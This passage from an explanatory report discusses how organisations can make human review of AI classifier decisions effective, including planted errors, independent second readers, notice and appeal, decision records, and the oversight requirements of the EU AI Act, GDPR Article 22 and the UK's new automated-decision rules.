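The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were all wrong dates and misspelled suppliers, reviewers might catch 82% of them but only 31% of the errors that depend on a rule. Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert in the unflagged pile, where a person would read 172 documents on average to find one that should have been flagged.

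A second reader is useful when a wrong flag does serious harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared trained reviewers' labels for online content with labels that experts had settled. Using a majority vote of three reviewers instead of a single reviewer tripled the reading and raised the F1 score modestly, by 3.4 points in one policy area and 2.7 in another.

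A second reader can help more if the office chooses a rule that guards against the more harmful mistake. Suppose each reader overturns 60% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the office cancels a contract only if every reader upholds the flag.

| | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 380 | 405 | 52% |
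| Two readers | 152 | about 365 | 71% |

The second reader needs to read only the 785 documents whose flag the first reader upheld, which takes about 390 hours. The second reader will also reject some correct flags, so this rule suits cancellations but not a search for patients at risk.

The gain will be smaller if both readers make the same mistakes, and showing both the model's label makes that more likely. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Agreement among reviewers who have seen the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The second reader should record a label before seeing the model's or the first reader's.

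### Notice and appeal

The person or organisation affected often knows facts that neither the model nor the reviewer has seen. A supplier can point to the annex that lists its ward nurses, and an asylum applicant can explain what a summary left out. A useful notice would give them the criterion, the label and the passage or missing evidence behind it, and would tell them that a model was used. It would also explain how to object, and would arrive early enough for them to do so before the decision takes effect.

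Someone who did not make the original decision should then read the full document and any new evidence. A reviewer who handles an appeal against their own decision has that decision to defend as well as the model's answer.

Appeals cannot replace careful review. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for human intervention, and that a remedy can take a long time. Suppose weak review leaves 570 wrong cancellations and half the affected suppliers appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, 285 wrong cancellations remain. The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of the error rate, because people who don't appeal may have equally good cases.

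### Records that make a decision checkable

People handling an appeal or audit need to reconstruct what happened. In the NEH case, nobody can reliably rerun Fox's classification because the model version is missing. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* describes a better practice, in which the researchers named the model, shared the codebook and archived all the model's raw outputs, so no result depended on running the model again.

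For each decision, the office should keep the following.

| Record | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| The document and the exact text sent to the model | whether the deciding passage reached the model |
| Model version, settings and date | which classifier produced the label |
| The full prompt, including the criterion | whether the office changed the rule between cases |
| The model's unedited output | what the reviewer could have seen |
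| The reviewer's label before and after seeing the model's | whether the model's label changed a right answer |
| The final decision, its reason and who made it | who had authority, and what an appeal should address |

With these records, a second person can find where a decision went wrong, and the office can search for other documents with the same error, though the records do not make the decision correct.

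### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and asylum.

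Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the article's start from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A tool that ranks job applicants could easily fall within these fields, but one that sorts a hospital's supply contracts probably would not.

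The Article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, even if a developer warns reviewers about automation bias, their employer may give them only two minutes per case.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest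 the decision. The Article protects individuals, so a company that loses a contract can't normally rely on it.

Green objects that, read literally, the Article does not apply to a decision if a human is even nominally involved. Regulators read it more strictly. According to Green, under European guidance, reviewers should weigh the algorithm's recommendation alongside all other relevant information.

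The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When such a decision has a significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for the most sensitive kinds of personal data.

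The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on draft guidance about these rules on 31 March 2026. According to a summary published by Chambers, a legal publisher, the ICO's position on recruitment is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Signing off a list after the rejection emails have gone out would not meet this requirement.

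Employers often fall short of this in practice. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on these tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the new guidance also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An employer could much more easily show that its reviewers' involvement was meaningful if it had recorded their independent labels, the share of planted errors they caught and the decisions they reversed.
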